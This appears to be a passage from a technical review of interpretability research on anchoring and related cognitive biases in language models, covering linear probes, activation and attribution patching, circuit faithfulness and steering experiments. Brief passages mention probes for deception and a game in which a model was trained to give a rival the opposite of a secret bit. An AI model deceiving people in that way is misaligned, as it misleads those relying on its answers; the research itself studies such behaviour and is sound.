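Huang and colleagues also applied the redesigned probes while the models wrote their answers. For 50 prompts per family, they computed the probe's output at every generated token, up to 256, and tested whether it still separated the two kinds of guidance. The table gives the AUC.

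| Family | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Information Processing | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Social | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Response | 0.52 | 0.86 |

In seven of the eight cases, the models' activations still carry information about the guidance during the answer. This adds to the prompt-only results, since the model could have stopped representing the guidance once it began to write. But it is only weak evidence that the probe detects the bias itself, because the guidance stays in the context and attention can retrieve it at every token. The probe could also be responding to differences in the text of the answers, as a model that has just read that demographic information is unreliable may repeat the point.

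The ranking of the families also changes, with Social going from the lowest accuracy on prompts to the highest AUC during answers. Llama's Response probe goes from 100% accuracy at its best layer to an AUC of 0.52, which is close to chance. Huang and colleagues trained the probes only on the last token of a prompt, and activations inside an answer may be too different for the same boundary to work. Qwen's probe outputs are also unstable, ranging from 0.1 to 0.99 within a single answer. That would make it difficult to use the probe as a live warning of bias, which is one of the applications Huang and colleagues propose.

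A more informative analysis would compare answers written under the same guidance. If those with higher probe outputs were more often biased, the probe would be tracking something about the bias. The AUC values in the table can't show whether this is the case, because they measure how well the probe separates answers written under the two kinds of guidance.

### Anchors printed on images

Even a probe that avoided all these problems and detected the anchor itself might not reveal how much the anchor affects the model. The clearest evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed a line such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on 700 street-level photographs from 14 cities, making six versions of each photograph with the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Six models then rated the visual appeal of each version from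 0 to 10.

The study measures susceptibility with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in a model's ratings that the printed number accounts for. This share ranged from 0.18 for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B. When asked for a rating without step-by-step analysis, Qwen3-VL-8B copied the printed number when it was 2, 4, 6 or 8, whatever the photograph showed.

Shalankin trained probes to identify which of the six numbers was on the image, keeping all versions of a photograph on the same side of each train-test split. The probes covered every model except Qwen3-VL-8B, which was available only through an interface that doesn't expose activations. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. At their best layers, the probes were 99.95% to 100% accurate in all five models, whose η² values range from 0.18 to 0.63. The probe for Gemma-4-E4B, the least susceptible model, reached 99.98%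 and was already 99% accurate at layer 6.

A probe can therefore recover the number almost equally well from all the models, even though the number shifts some models' ratings much more than others'. Since Gemma-4-E4B encodes the number but resists it, something later in the computation must limit its effect on the rating.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the susceptibility figures. First, η² depends both on how far the anchor moves a model's ratings and on how much they vary for other reasons. One model with an η² of 0.63 shifted by 1.36 points on average, while another with 0.55 shifted by 2.24. The average shifts still vary widely among the probed models, from 0.63 to 2.24 points, so the contrast with the probes holds. Second, and more seriously, "Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, and a model that follows it is not necessarily anchoring. Shalankin tried other wordings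 on three models. "Another person rated this 8/10" generally had the weakest effect, and a bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

Shalankin also trained probes to predict a model's rating of the original photograph from its activations. In four of the five models, these worked best at a deeper layer than the one where recognition of the number levelled off. In Gemma-4-E4B, for example, the layers were 29 and 12. In the fifth model, Gemma-3-4b, both were at layer 34, although Shalankin claims the pattern holds for all five. The results fit the idea that recognising the number and forming the rating are separate steps, but the evidence is only correlational because Shalankin changed the images and never the activations.

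*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features of Llama-3.2-1B contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's next-token prediction, for four concepts including sentiment and truthfulness. Removing the features that contribute only to the probe's score changed none of the model's top predictions, while removing those that contribute only to the prediction changed all of them and left the probe's score almost the same. Some of this follows from how the study selected the features, but the results still show that a probe can rely on information that plays little part in the model's answer.

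### Labels from behaviour

The most useful change to a bias probe is to label each activation by what the model did. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues did this in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) for seven biases in five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each bias comes from a misleading cue in a multiple-choice question, such as a user's remark that C is probably the answer. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. They labelled an activation "flipped" if the cue made the model switch to the suggested wrong answer, and "resisted" if the model kept the correct one.

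Every prompt in both groups contains a cue, so a probe can't separate the groups just by detecting one. Gupta and colleagues used the difference between the mean flipped and mean resisted activations as the probe's direction. They computed it from all but one of their source datasets and tested it on the remaining one. The mean AUC was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model, against about 0.50 for random directions. All 116 combinations of bias, dataset and model beat their random baseline. AUCs for individual biases ranged from 0.60 to 0.88.

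These scores aren't directly comparable with the 97.8% average accuracy in CogBias because the models, tasks and metrics differ, but they are probably a much better guide to how well a linear direction can predict biased answers. Gupta and colleagues also found that subtracting the direction restored 7–20% of the flipped answers, compared with under 5% for a random direction, so the subtracted direction has at least some influence on behaviour.

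An unsure model is easier to sway, so a direction that separates flipped from resisted cases, as labelled by the model's behaviour, could partly measure uncertainty about the question. One way to test this is to remove the cue and see whether the activations still predict which questions the model would have flipped on. Gupta and colleagues ran a version of this test on base models, which have had no instruction tuning, using the same questions and the labels from each model's tuned counterpart. Without the cue, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54, so the base models' activations held little information about which questions were vulnerable. However, a tuned model may represent its own uncertainty more clearly, and the comparison for the tuned models was with random directions. Their AUCs of 0.69–0.82 could therefore still partly reflect uncertainty.

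Including cases where the possible labels disagree also helps. Jayabahu shows this with a game in which a model learned to reveal a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. With an ally, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either one. On trials with a rival, such a probe at the final layer had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as much training data. An equivalent dataset for bias would include plenty of cases in which the model was warned against the bias but still gave a biased answer, or was encouraged toward it but gave an unbiased one.

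### New biases and new wordings

Anyone who claims to have found a general bias direction should test it on types of bias absent from training. Gupta and colleagues used the direction from one bias to predict flips caused by another. Within a group of four biases, the average AUC was 0.79 on Qwen but only 0.55 on Llama. They also tried to predict a bias's flips with a direction pooled from all the other biases, but the bias's own direction predicted better in every case they evaluated on those two models.

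Even two biases that resemble anchoring didn't share a direction. In one, the user suggests an answer, and in the other, the prompt includes a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.40 on Gemma and −0.25 on Llama, so a probe that works for one kind of anchor may fail on another, at least in some models.

A probe has to be tested on new wording as well as a new type of bias. In CogBias, a probe could train on 29 types of Judgment bias and pass a test on the thirtieth by recognising the same guidance. When Jayabahu held out both the wordings and the game episodes in the experiment with no lies, the AUC for identifying the instruction fell from at least 0.989 to between 0.66 and 0.95, depending on the layer. The probe also had fewer examples to learn from, so new wording may not explain the whole fall. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them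 All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes, so a result from one pair of texts could easily be very different with another.

### Control tasks and text baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, call their random-label check a control task. To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by recognising individual words. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

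A control task is a tougher check than the permutation test in CogBias because it keeps a pattern that the probe can learn and removes only the pattern's meaning. The permutation test shuffles labels separately for every example, which leaves no pattern to learn, so any probe falls to about 50% on new data.

The control labels should follow whatever shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising their position. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in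 the main analysis had positive selectivity against the second control, so they were detecting more than position. Their selectivity averaged 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The CogBias probe may only be recognising the guidance text. A control task to test this would need many texts, some encouraging the mental shortcut and some warning against it, each with its own random label. If the probe did much better on the real labels than on the random ones, it would be detecting whether a text encourages the shortcut or warns against it. A single pair of texts can't support this test, because giving them different random labels either reproduces the real labels or reverses them. The probe does equally well both ways, so its selectivity is zero.

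An easier check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) included this baseline when it probed four reasoning models for signs of giving in to a user's suggestion. For one of them, Falcon-H1R, the text classifiers beat the probes by 8.7%. When that happens, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the activations contain information beyond the text.

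## Where inside a model does an anchor act?

A probe can recover an anchor from a model's activations even when the anchor barely affects the answer. To find out which activations carry the effect, researchers overwrite some of them and check whether the answer changes. Two studies used this method on anchoring, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They suggest that an anchor acts fairly early in Llama models and later in Qwen models, through very many connections between attention heads (the units that make up an attention block). Neither study provides a steering direction.

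### Activation patching

The standard technique is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. For anchoring, they could look like this:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads a question without an anchor, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads the same question with an anchor, and the researcher records how the output changes.
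3. **Restored run.** The model reads the anchored question again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers continue from there.

If the output moves back towards the clean one, the replaced activation was carrying some of the anchor's effect. Suppose a model's preference for the correct answer over the anchor is 3 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the restored run. The patch then reversed (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 75%, of the drop the anchor caused. Repeating the restored run for every head shows where the anchor acts.

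A researcher can also patch in the other direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two directions can identify different components as important. Suppose a model answers correctly as long as at least one of two heads is free of the anchor's influence. Restoring either head fixes the anchored run, so both look important. But corrupting either head in the clean run changes nothing, since the other is enough for a correct answer, and both look irrelevant. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

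### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component on each prompt. Testing edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input, takes more runs. Even GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that finds how sensitive an output is to each activation:

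estimated effect = (change in the activation) · (slope of the output with respect to that activation)

Suppose patching would change an activation from 0 to 2, and the slope at 0 is 0.5. The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is right only if the slope stays at 0.5 from 0 to 2. If the slope falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1, the true effect is 0.6. If the slope is zero at the starting point, the estimate is zero, however large the true effect.

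These errors can be large in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for individual edges and found an R² of only 0.27, with the estimates about twice as large as the exact effects. Hanna and colleagues reduce these errors by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. In the example, the average slope is 0.3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.6.

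### Causal tracing on ten questions

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, by Yiming Huang and colleagues (not the group behind CogBias), introduced SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human annotators filtered them and looked up the true values. In the 60 "semantic" questions, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor and then estimates it, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Each of the 40 "numerical" questions follows an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114."

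Eleven models answered the questions, but the search for a mechanism used only one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ten questions that had shown anchoring in it (six semantic and four numerical). Yiming Huang and colleagues corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of selected tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. They then restored the activations one token and one layer at a time, separately for attention and feed-forward blocks. The score for each patch was

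D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A high score means that the patch brought the model's next-token probabilities much closer to those in the clean run.

For the semantic questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had a clear effect through the attention blocks, but they were not clearly more important than the subject of the final question. They mattered less in the feed-forward blocks. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect. The anchor tokens mattered only before the middle layers. The pattern for numerical questions was similar, and the anchor contributed less than the question's subject. Yiming Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in the early stage when the model combines pieces of words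 into meaningful units.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The clean run is the full prompt, including the anchor, so restoring a token scores well if it helps reproduce the model's original output for any reason. Without "higher" or the subject of the question, a model will give different probabilities whether or not it is prone to anchoring. Comparing prompts with and without an anchor would isolate the anchor's effect much better.

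A simpler explanation for why anchor tokens matter only in early layers is that attention passes their influence to later tokens in those layers. After that, restoring the anchor's own activations makes little difference. The layer where the anchor tokens stop mattering is therefore where this transfer is complete, but the answer could still shift much later, at the final token. The study reports most other tokens, including the final one, only as averages, so a strong late effect at the final token would be hard to see.

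The use of noise is another reason for doubt. Zhang and Nanda repeated an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL with two kinds of corruption. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, gave a much weaker peak. They suspect that noise puts the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Swapping one anchor for another would avoid this problem.

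### The slot-machine experiment

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, is a better-controlled study. It turns 100 estimation questions from a collection of anchoring experiments on people into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. In one example, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49.

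A sentence about a slot machine, with one of the anchors in it, comes before the question. The control prompt replaces the anchor with a string of X's that takes up the same number of tokens, so the two prompts are equally long and differ only in the anchor. Because slot machines are random, the anchor gives no hint about the answer.

The model answers with a letter, and the researchers shuffle the options to cancel out preferences for particular letters or positions. They measure anchoring at the answer with a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities:

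m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

The correct option is e^m times as likely as the anchor option, so a fall in m means that the correct option has become less likely relative to the anchor option. An anchor's effect is Δm, the value of m with the anchor minus its value in the control. The table shows the average Δm and the shift in the expected answer as a percentage of the range of the options.

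| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Δm, low anchor | Δm, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11.2% | +13.4% | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14.1% | +20.2% | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.5% | +4.2% | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.3% | +2.3% | −0.78 | −1.41 |

All four models move in the expected direction after both anchors. Because the options run from one anchor to the other, the sizes of the two shifts add up to roughly the anchoring index. That index is about 0.34 for the tuned Qwen model, 0.25 for the base Qwen model, and under 0.1 for both Llama models. The changes in m vary much more. A Δm of −7.10 multiplies the odds of the anchor option against the correct one by about 1,200, while a Δm of −0.31 multiplies them by only 1.4.

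The search for a mechanism uses m, so it matters how closely m tracks anchoring. Across questions, the correlation between the fall in m and the shift in the expected answer ranges from 0.18 (tuned Llama, high anchors) to 0.75 (base Llama, high anchors). Where the correlation is 0.18, a circuit that explains m may explain little of the anchoring. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a difference of this kind can change because one answer gains or because the other loses. So m can fall when a number in the prompt makes the model less sure of the correct option without pulling it towards the anchor.

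The results also depend on the multiple-choice format. The tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options, where the high anchor lowered its expected answer by 42% of the range. Nobody has shown that the same pathways operate when a model writes its own estimate, with or without reasoning first.

### How much of the effect does a circuit carry?

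A circuit is a part of the model that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman use attribution patching to rank either nodes (whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks) or edges, then keep the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. To test it, they run the control prompt, leave the circuit alone, and replace every other activation with its value from the anchored run. The circuit's faithfulness is

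f = (m with the circuit protected − m with nothing protected) / (m in the control run − m with nothing protected)

If m is 3 in the control run, 1 with nothing protected, and 2.6 with the circuit protected, then f is (2.6 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.8. Protecting the circuit from the anchor has prevented 80% of the drop in m.

They repeat this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and take the area under the resulting curve. The table shows the range across the four models and both anchors.

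| Circuit made of | One slope per estimate | Averaged slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.36–0.67 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Edges | 0.84–0.96 | 0.92–0.97 |

Random sets of edges score between 0.25 and 0.33. A useless ranking should score 0.25, because if a set recovers nothing at 50% of the edges and everything at 100%, the area under the straight line between these points is ½ × 0.5 × 1. The worst node circuits are therefore not far above the minimum.

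Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman conclude that anchoring is better understood as a matter of pathways than of isolated "biased" components. Their comparison of node and edge circuits is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the gap between the two is probably not specific to anchoring. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark whose framework they follow, node circuits also do worse on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic and identifying who received a gift. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to how circuit size is measured. Including one node counts as including all the edges that leave it, so a node circuit of a given size has to include many edges that may not matter.

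The area also gives little information about small circuits, because 90% of it comes from circuits with more than a tenth of the edges. With only the top 5% of edges, faithfulness ranges from 0.41 to 1.07, depending on the model and the anchor. Even a circuit of that size is large. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers. With just one edge per pair, the top 5% would contain more than 25,000 edges.

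Of the top 5% of edges, 68–80% connect one attention head to another, compared with 95–96% of all edges in the models. Edges between attention heads and feed-forward blocks make up about 30% of the top edges in base Qwen, but under 5% of all edges. Edges from one feed-forward block to another are rare even in the selected circuits. Attention therefore carries most of the signal, and feed-forward blocks process some of it.

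### Low anchors, high anchors and depth

Within each model, the top 5% of edges for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors share 66–71% of their members, compared with 5% for two random sets of this size. The two circuits are also largely interchangeable, since using the high-anchor circuit on low-anchor prompts, or the reverse, changes the area under the curve by at most about 0.04.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of anchor affect m through many of the same edges, but some of those edges may have little to do with anchors. The correct option is part of m in both cases, so edges that help the model pick the correct letter should rank highly for both. Comparing these circuits with one for ordinary multiple-choice questions would show how much of the overlap comes from answering the question.

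The depth of the circuits differs by model family. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman add up the attribution scores by the layer where each edge starts. In the Qwen models most of the total is in the middle and late layers, while in the Llama models the scores are concentrated earlier and fall sharply after the midpoint. Within each model, the profiles across layers are almost identical for low and high anchors, with correlations above 0.99.

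Both anchoring studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the effect in its earlier layers. They use very different methods, so their agreement makes the finding more credible for this model. The Qwen results make it unlikely that anchoring acts in the earlier layers of language models generally.

### Base and tuned versions

Instruction tuning leaves the circuits in broadly the same place. A base model and its tuned counterpart share 64–66% of their top edges, nearly as many as the low- and high-anchor circuits of a single model share. But the shared edges don't work equally well. The table gives the faithfulness of different 5% circuits on low-anchor prompts.

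| Model tested | Its own low-anchor circuit | Its own high-anchor circuit | Low-anchor circuit of its base or tuned counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

In the base model, the tuned Qwen model's circuit preserves only 29% of the difference, compared with 92% for the base model's own circuit. In the tuned model, the base circuit overshoots, leaving m well above its control value. Larger circuits and most of the high-anchor ones transfer much better. These results are a clear example of why Hanna and colleagues warned that overlap is no substitute for faithfulness, since faithfulness ranges from 0.17 to 1.86 while overlap stays nearly constant at about two thirds.

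The table also gives a reason to treat the exact list of edges with caution. In all four models, the circuit found with high anchors preserves more of the low-anchor difference than the circuit found with low anchors does, which would be odd if the edge rankings were accurate. Attribution scores are approximations, and they rate each edge separately, although edges can compensate for each other or have opposite effects.

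### Could a few heads control the effect?

The tens of thousands of edges in a circuit may not all matter independently, because many of them may lead to the same few places. A head in the middle of Llama, for example, can receive input from several hundred earlier heads. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found such a bottleneck for persuasion, a related effect. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a passage arguing for a wrong answer, then restored one component at a time to its value from a neutral prompt. Restoring most components had almost no effect. In Llama-3, restoring a head in layer 17 had the largest effect. This head copies whichever option it attends to, and a one-dimensional feature in the options' activations largely controls where it attends. Editing that feature changes the model's choice. Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in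 four model families.

Similar evidence exists for contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to give higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) first described it and found that it occurs even with random tokens. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the idea to whole sentences and reported that 2% to 4% of attention heads control it. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", in which the first sentence makes the distractor "Tokyo" more likely as the next word. Such prompts reduce the correct answer's lead over the distractor, and switching off 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B more than reversed the average reduction.

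Entrainment could explain part of anchoring when a model writes out a number, since the anchor is a token in the prompt. It can't fully explain anchoring in the slot-machine experiment, where the model answers with a letter and must first connect the anchor to the right option. It is still unknown whether anchoring has a bottleneck like the one for persuasion. Exact patching of individual heads on the slot-machine prompts would be a good way to look for one.

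### From a circuit to a steering vector

One vector added to the residual stream can change the input to thousands of edges, so an effective steering direction may exist even though the anchoring circuits are large. But the circuits don't provide that direction, because an edge can have a high attribution score for its effect on m even if the anchor changes the activation in different directions for different questions. Patching avoids this problem by inserting values saved from the same question, whereas steering normally uses one vector for all questions.

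Low and high anchors may need different steering vectors even if they act through the same parts of the model. Suppose that, relative to the control, a high anchor shifts an activation by (2, 0) and a low anchor shifts it by (−2, 0). The same edges could carry both shifts, in which case the two circuits would overlap almost completely. But subtracting the high-anchor vector (2, 0) from an activation with a low anchor would change the shift from (−2, 0) to (−4, 0), doubling the error. A mean-difference vector computed from equal numbers of both would be (0, 0) and have no effect. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman suggest that low and high anchors may not need separate treatment. That is plausible for choosing where to intervene, but the vector may still have to depend on which side of the answer the anchor is on. They did not test steering or any other mitigation.

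The circuits may not show which layer is best to steer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited the model's weights at different layers to change each fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing result for that fact and layer explained 1.6%. Steering against a bias is different from editing a fact, but it would be sensible to try several layers instead of relying on the attribution profile.

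Successful steering is also poor evidence of where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started from 16 attention heads that probes had identified as important for truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering these heads with a standard method worked much better than steering 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each set, random sets often did just as well. They also tried intervening on 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the result of fine-tuning across the whole model.

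## How much does steering reduce bias, and does the direction matter?

Steering lowered the bias score in all four CogBias families, but random directions lowered it almost as much as the directions Huang and colleagues extracted for this purpose. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction. In experiments that count only a correct answer as a success, learned directions did much better than random ones but still corrected only a minority of the biased answers. None of these experiments gives a separate result for irrelevant numbers used as anchors, so the evidence on anchoring is indirect.

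### The CogBias steering experiment

Huang and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with mean-difference vectors scaled to length 1. The vectors came from the redesigned prompts, in which one block of guidance encourages a mental shortcut and the other warns against it. During generation, they subtracted α times the vector at every token position. They tried 31 values of α from 0 to 3 at three early layers (5, 10 and 15 in Llama, and 0, 5 and 10 in Qwen), with 100 test samples per family.

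The outcome is the bias score, the share of responses that meet a family's criterion for bias:

- In Judgment, the answer to the biased prompt differs from the answer to the control prompt. Any difference seems to count, whereas the behavioural experiments required a shift of at least two options.
- In Information Processing, the model's choice depends on the order of the two responses.
- In Social, the model gives a definite answer to a question that the context doesn't settle.
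- In Response, the model chooses by position. This is a pattern over many answers, and the paper doesn't explain how to classify a single answer.

The table gives the settings that Huang and colleagues selected as the best trade-offs between lower bias and factual accuracy. The reductions are averages over the two models.

| Family | Reduction | Llama layer | Llama α | Qwen layer | Qwen α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
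| Judgment | 27.9% | 15 | 2.6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Information Processing | 28.4% | 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Social | 29.7% | 15 | 1.7 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Response | 26.0% | 15 | 1.6 | 10 | 0.3 |

Steering reduces bias by 26% to 32% in individual models. Picking the best of 93 settings tends to exaggerate an effect, because some settings do well by luck. Huang and colleagues report a gap of at most 0.22 points between the prompt templates used to build the vectors and held-out templates, so such exaggeration is probably not the main problem with the results.

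They interpret the settings as evidence that "deep" biases (Judgment and Information Processing) need strong steering in early layers, while shallower ones (Social and Response) need only weak steering in later layers. This split is clear in Qwen. In Llama, three of the four families have the same best layer, and the steering strength α differs by less than a factor of two. Three of the eight settings also use α = 3.0, the highest value tested, so their true optima may be higher.

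The Judgment result covers a family of 30 bias types, not anchoring alone, so an even sample of 100 items would contain three or four on anchoring. The vector also has no obvious connection to anchors, since it comes from guidance about whether "prior examples of similar situations" reliably indicate what will happen. A direction that represents trust in past examples might also affect how a model treats an arbitrary number, but the experiment doesn't test this.

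### Points or percentages?

Huang and colleagues don't say whether the 26–32% reduction is relative or in percentage points. From a starting score of 0.5, a reduction of 28 percentage points would leave 0.22, while a relative reduction of 28% would leave 0.36.

There is evidence for both readings. Elsewhere, the paper describes reductions of roughly 0.05 to 0.09 in the score as "5–9%", which uses percentages to mean percentage points. But in the control experiments at α = 1.5, the learned Response direction lowered Llama's score by 0.13. That is 26% of 0.5, close to the 26.0% reported for Response, where Llama's best setting is α = 1.6. The relative reading is therefore more likely. If it's right, more than two thirds of the originally biased responses are still biased after steering.

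The starting score is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the unsteered baseline, but the starting scores in their preliminary sweep range from 0.469 to 0.730. The Social scores start at 0.54 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen, although without guidance these models wrongly gave a definite answer to only 10% and 17% of ambiguous questions. Guidance that recommends using demographic cues could account for some of the gap. Some reported changes, such as 0.062, aren't multiples of 0.01, so they can't be differences between two shares of 100 responses. They must be averages over several runs or come from a finer score than the one the paper defines.

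Huang and colleagues used weaker steering when they tested the models on 25 standard benchmarks, choosing settings that let a model keep at least half of its accuracy on simple factual questions. In Llama, α was 0.1 for every family, and the bias score fell by only 0.047 to 0.087. In Qwen, α ranged from 0.1 to 2.2, and the score fell by 0.128 to 0.151. The paper's abstract reports the 26–32% reduction together with Llama's negligible benchmark losses, but these results come from different experiments. Llama's large bias reductions required steering 16 to 30 times as strong as that used in the benchmark tests.

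### Random directions work almost as well

Huang and colleagues ran a random-direction control at α = 1.5, with 100 random vectors and 50 samples per family. The table shows the average change in the bias score, so a more negative number means a larger reduction in bias.

| Family | Model | Learned direction | Random directions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Llama | −0.121 | −0.111 | 0.63 |
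| Judgment | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.123 | 0.87 |
| Information Processing | Llama | −0.116 | −0.087 | 0.19 |
| Information Processing | Qwen | −0.117 | −0.100 | 0.45 |
| Social | Llama | −0.118 | −0.100 | 0.37 |
| Social | Qwen | −0.119 | −0.114 | 0.84 |
| Response | Llama | −0.130 | −0.145 | 0.51 |
| Response | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.122 | 0.94 |

The average reduction is 0.120 for the learned directions and 0.113 for the random ones, so random directions achieved 94% of the effect.

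Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that the learned directions "consistently outperform controls" by 1.6%, and call the advantage systematic and unidirectional. This contradicts their own table, where the random directions did better in three of the eight cases. If the two kinds of direction were equally good, the learned ones would still do better in at least five of eight comparisons 36% of the time. The average difference of 0.007 is about 1.5% of a starting score of 0.5, which may be how they arrived at 1.6%.

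The individual tests have little statistical power, so a p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that learned and random directions work equally well. For Information Processing in Llama, random directions reduced bias only three quarters as much as the learned one. It is quite possible that learned directions have a small real advantage, but it would account for only a small part of the reduction. A practitioner could get most of the benefit from a random direction, without collecting any paired prompts.

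Directions exactly perpendicular to the learned ones also worked about as well, with p-values between 0.25 and 0.95. This adds little to the first control, since random directions in 8,192 dimensions are already almost perpendicular to any given vector, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√8192, or 0.011.

In a third control, Huang and colleagues steered each family with the vectors from the other three. The average change was −0.13, compared with −0.14 for a family's own vector (p = 0.61). In the main text, they interpret this as a sign that the vectors capture something common to many biases, but in the appendix they interpret it as the effect of general disturbance. The random-direction results favour the second interpretation, because there is no reason to expect a random vector to contain anything common to biases.

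Reversing the sign would be another good test, because adding v should raise the bias score if v represents a bias, but lower it if any disturbance lowers the score. The preliminary sweep included values of α from −10 to 10, but Huang and colleagues list results from it only for positive values.

### How can a score fall without better judgment?

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 30%, and a model answers 20% after a low anchor and 40% after a high one. The model shows anchoring, and each answer is wrong by 10 points. Steering then damages the model so badly that it answers "50%" to everything. The two answers are now identical, so steering would look completely successful if we measured only anchoring, but each answer is wrong by 20 points.

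Every family in CogBias has a similar loophole. In Information Processing, the model chooses between "System Star" and "System Square". The names stay with their responses when the order changes, so a model that always answers "System Star" shows no order bias. In Social, a model can get a perfect score by always answering that it can't tell. In Response, a model that chooses at random shows no preference for a position.

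Something like this seems to have happened at high strengths in the preliminary sweep. Huang and colleagues tried eight layers, from 0 to 70, and found settings where the bias score was exactly 0 for every family in both models. Llama reached 0 at layer 10 with α between 3 and 5, and Qwen at layer 0 with α of 7 or 8. They also tested factual accuracy with ten questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is 2 + 2?", accepting any output that contained the expected answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at α = 0.5 and to 0% at α = 1 and above.

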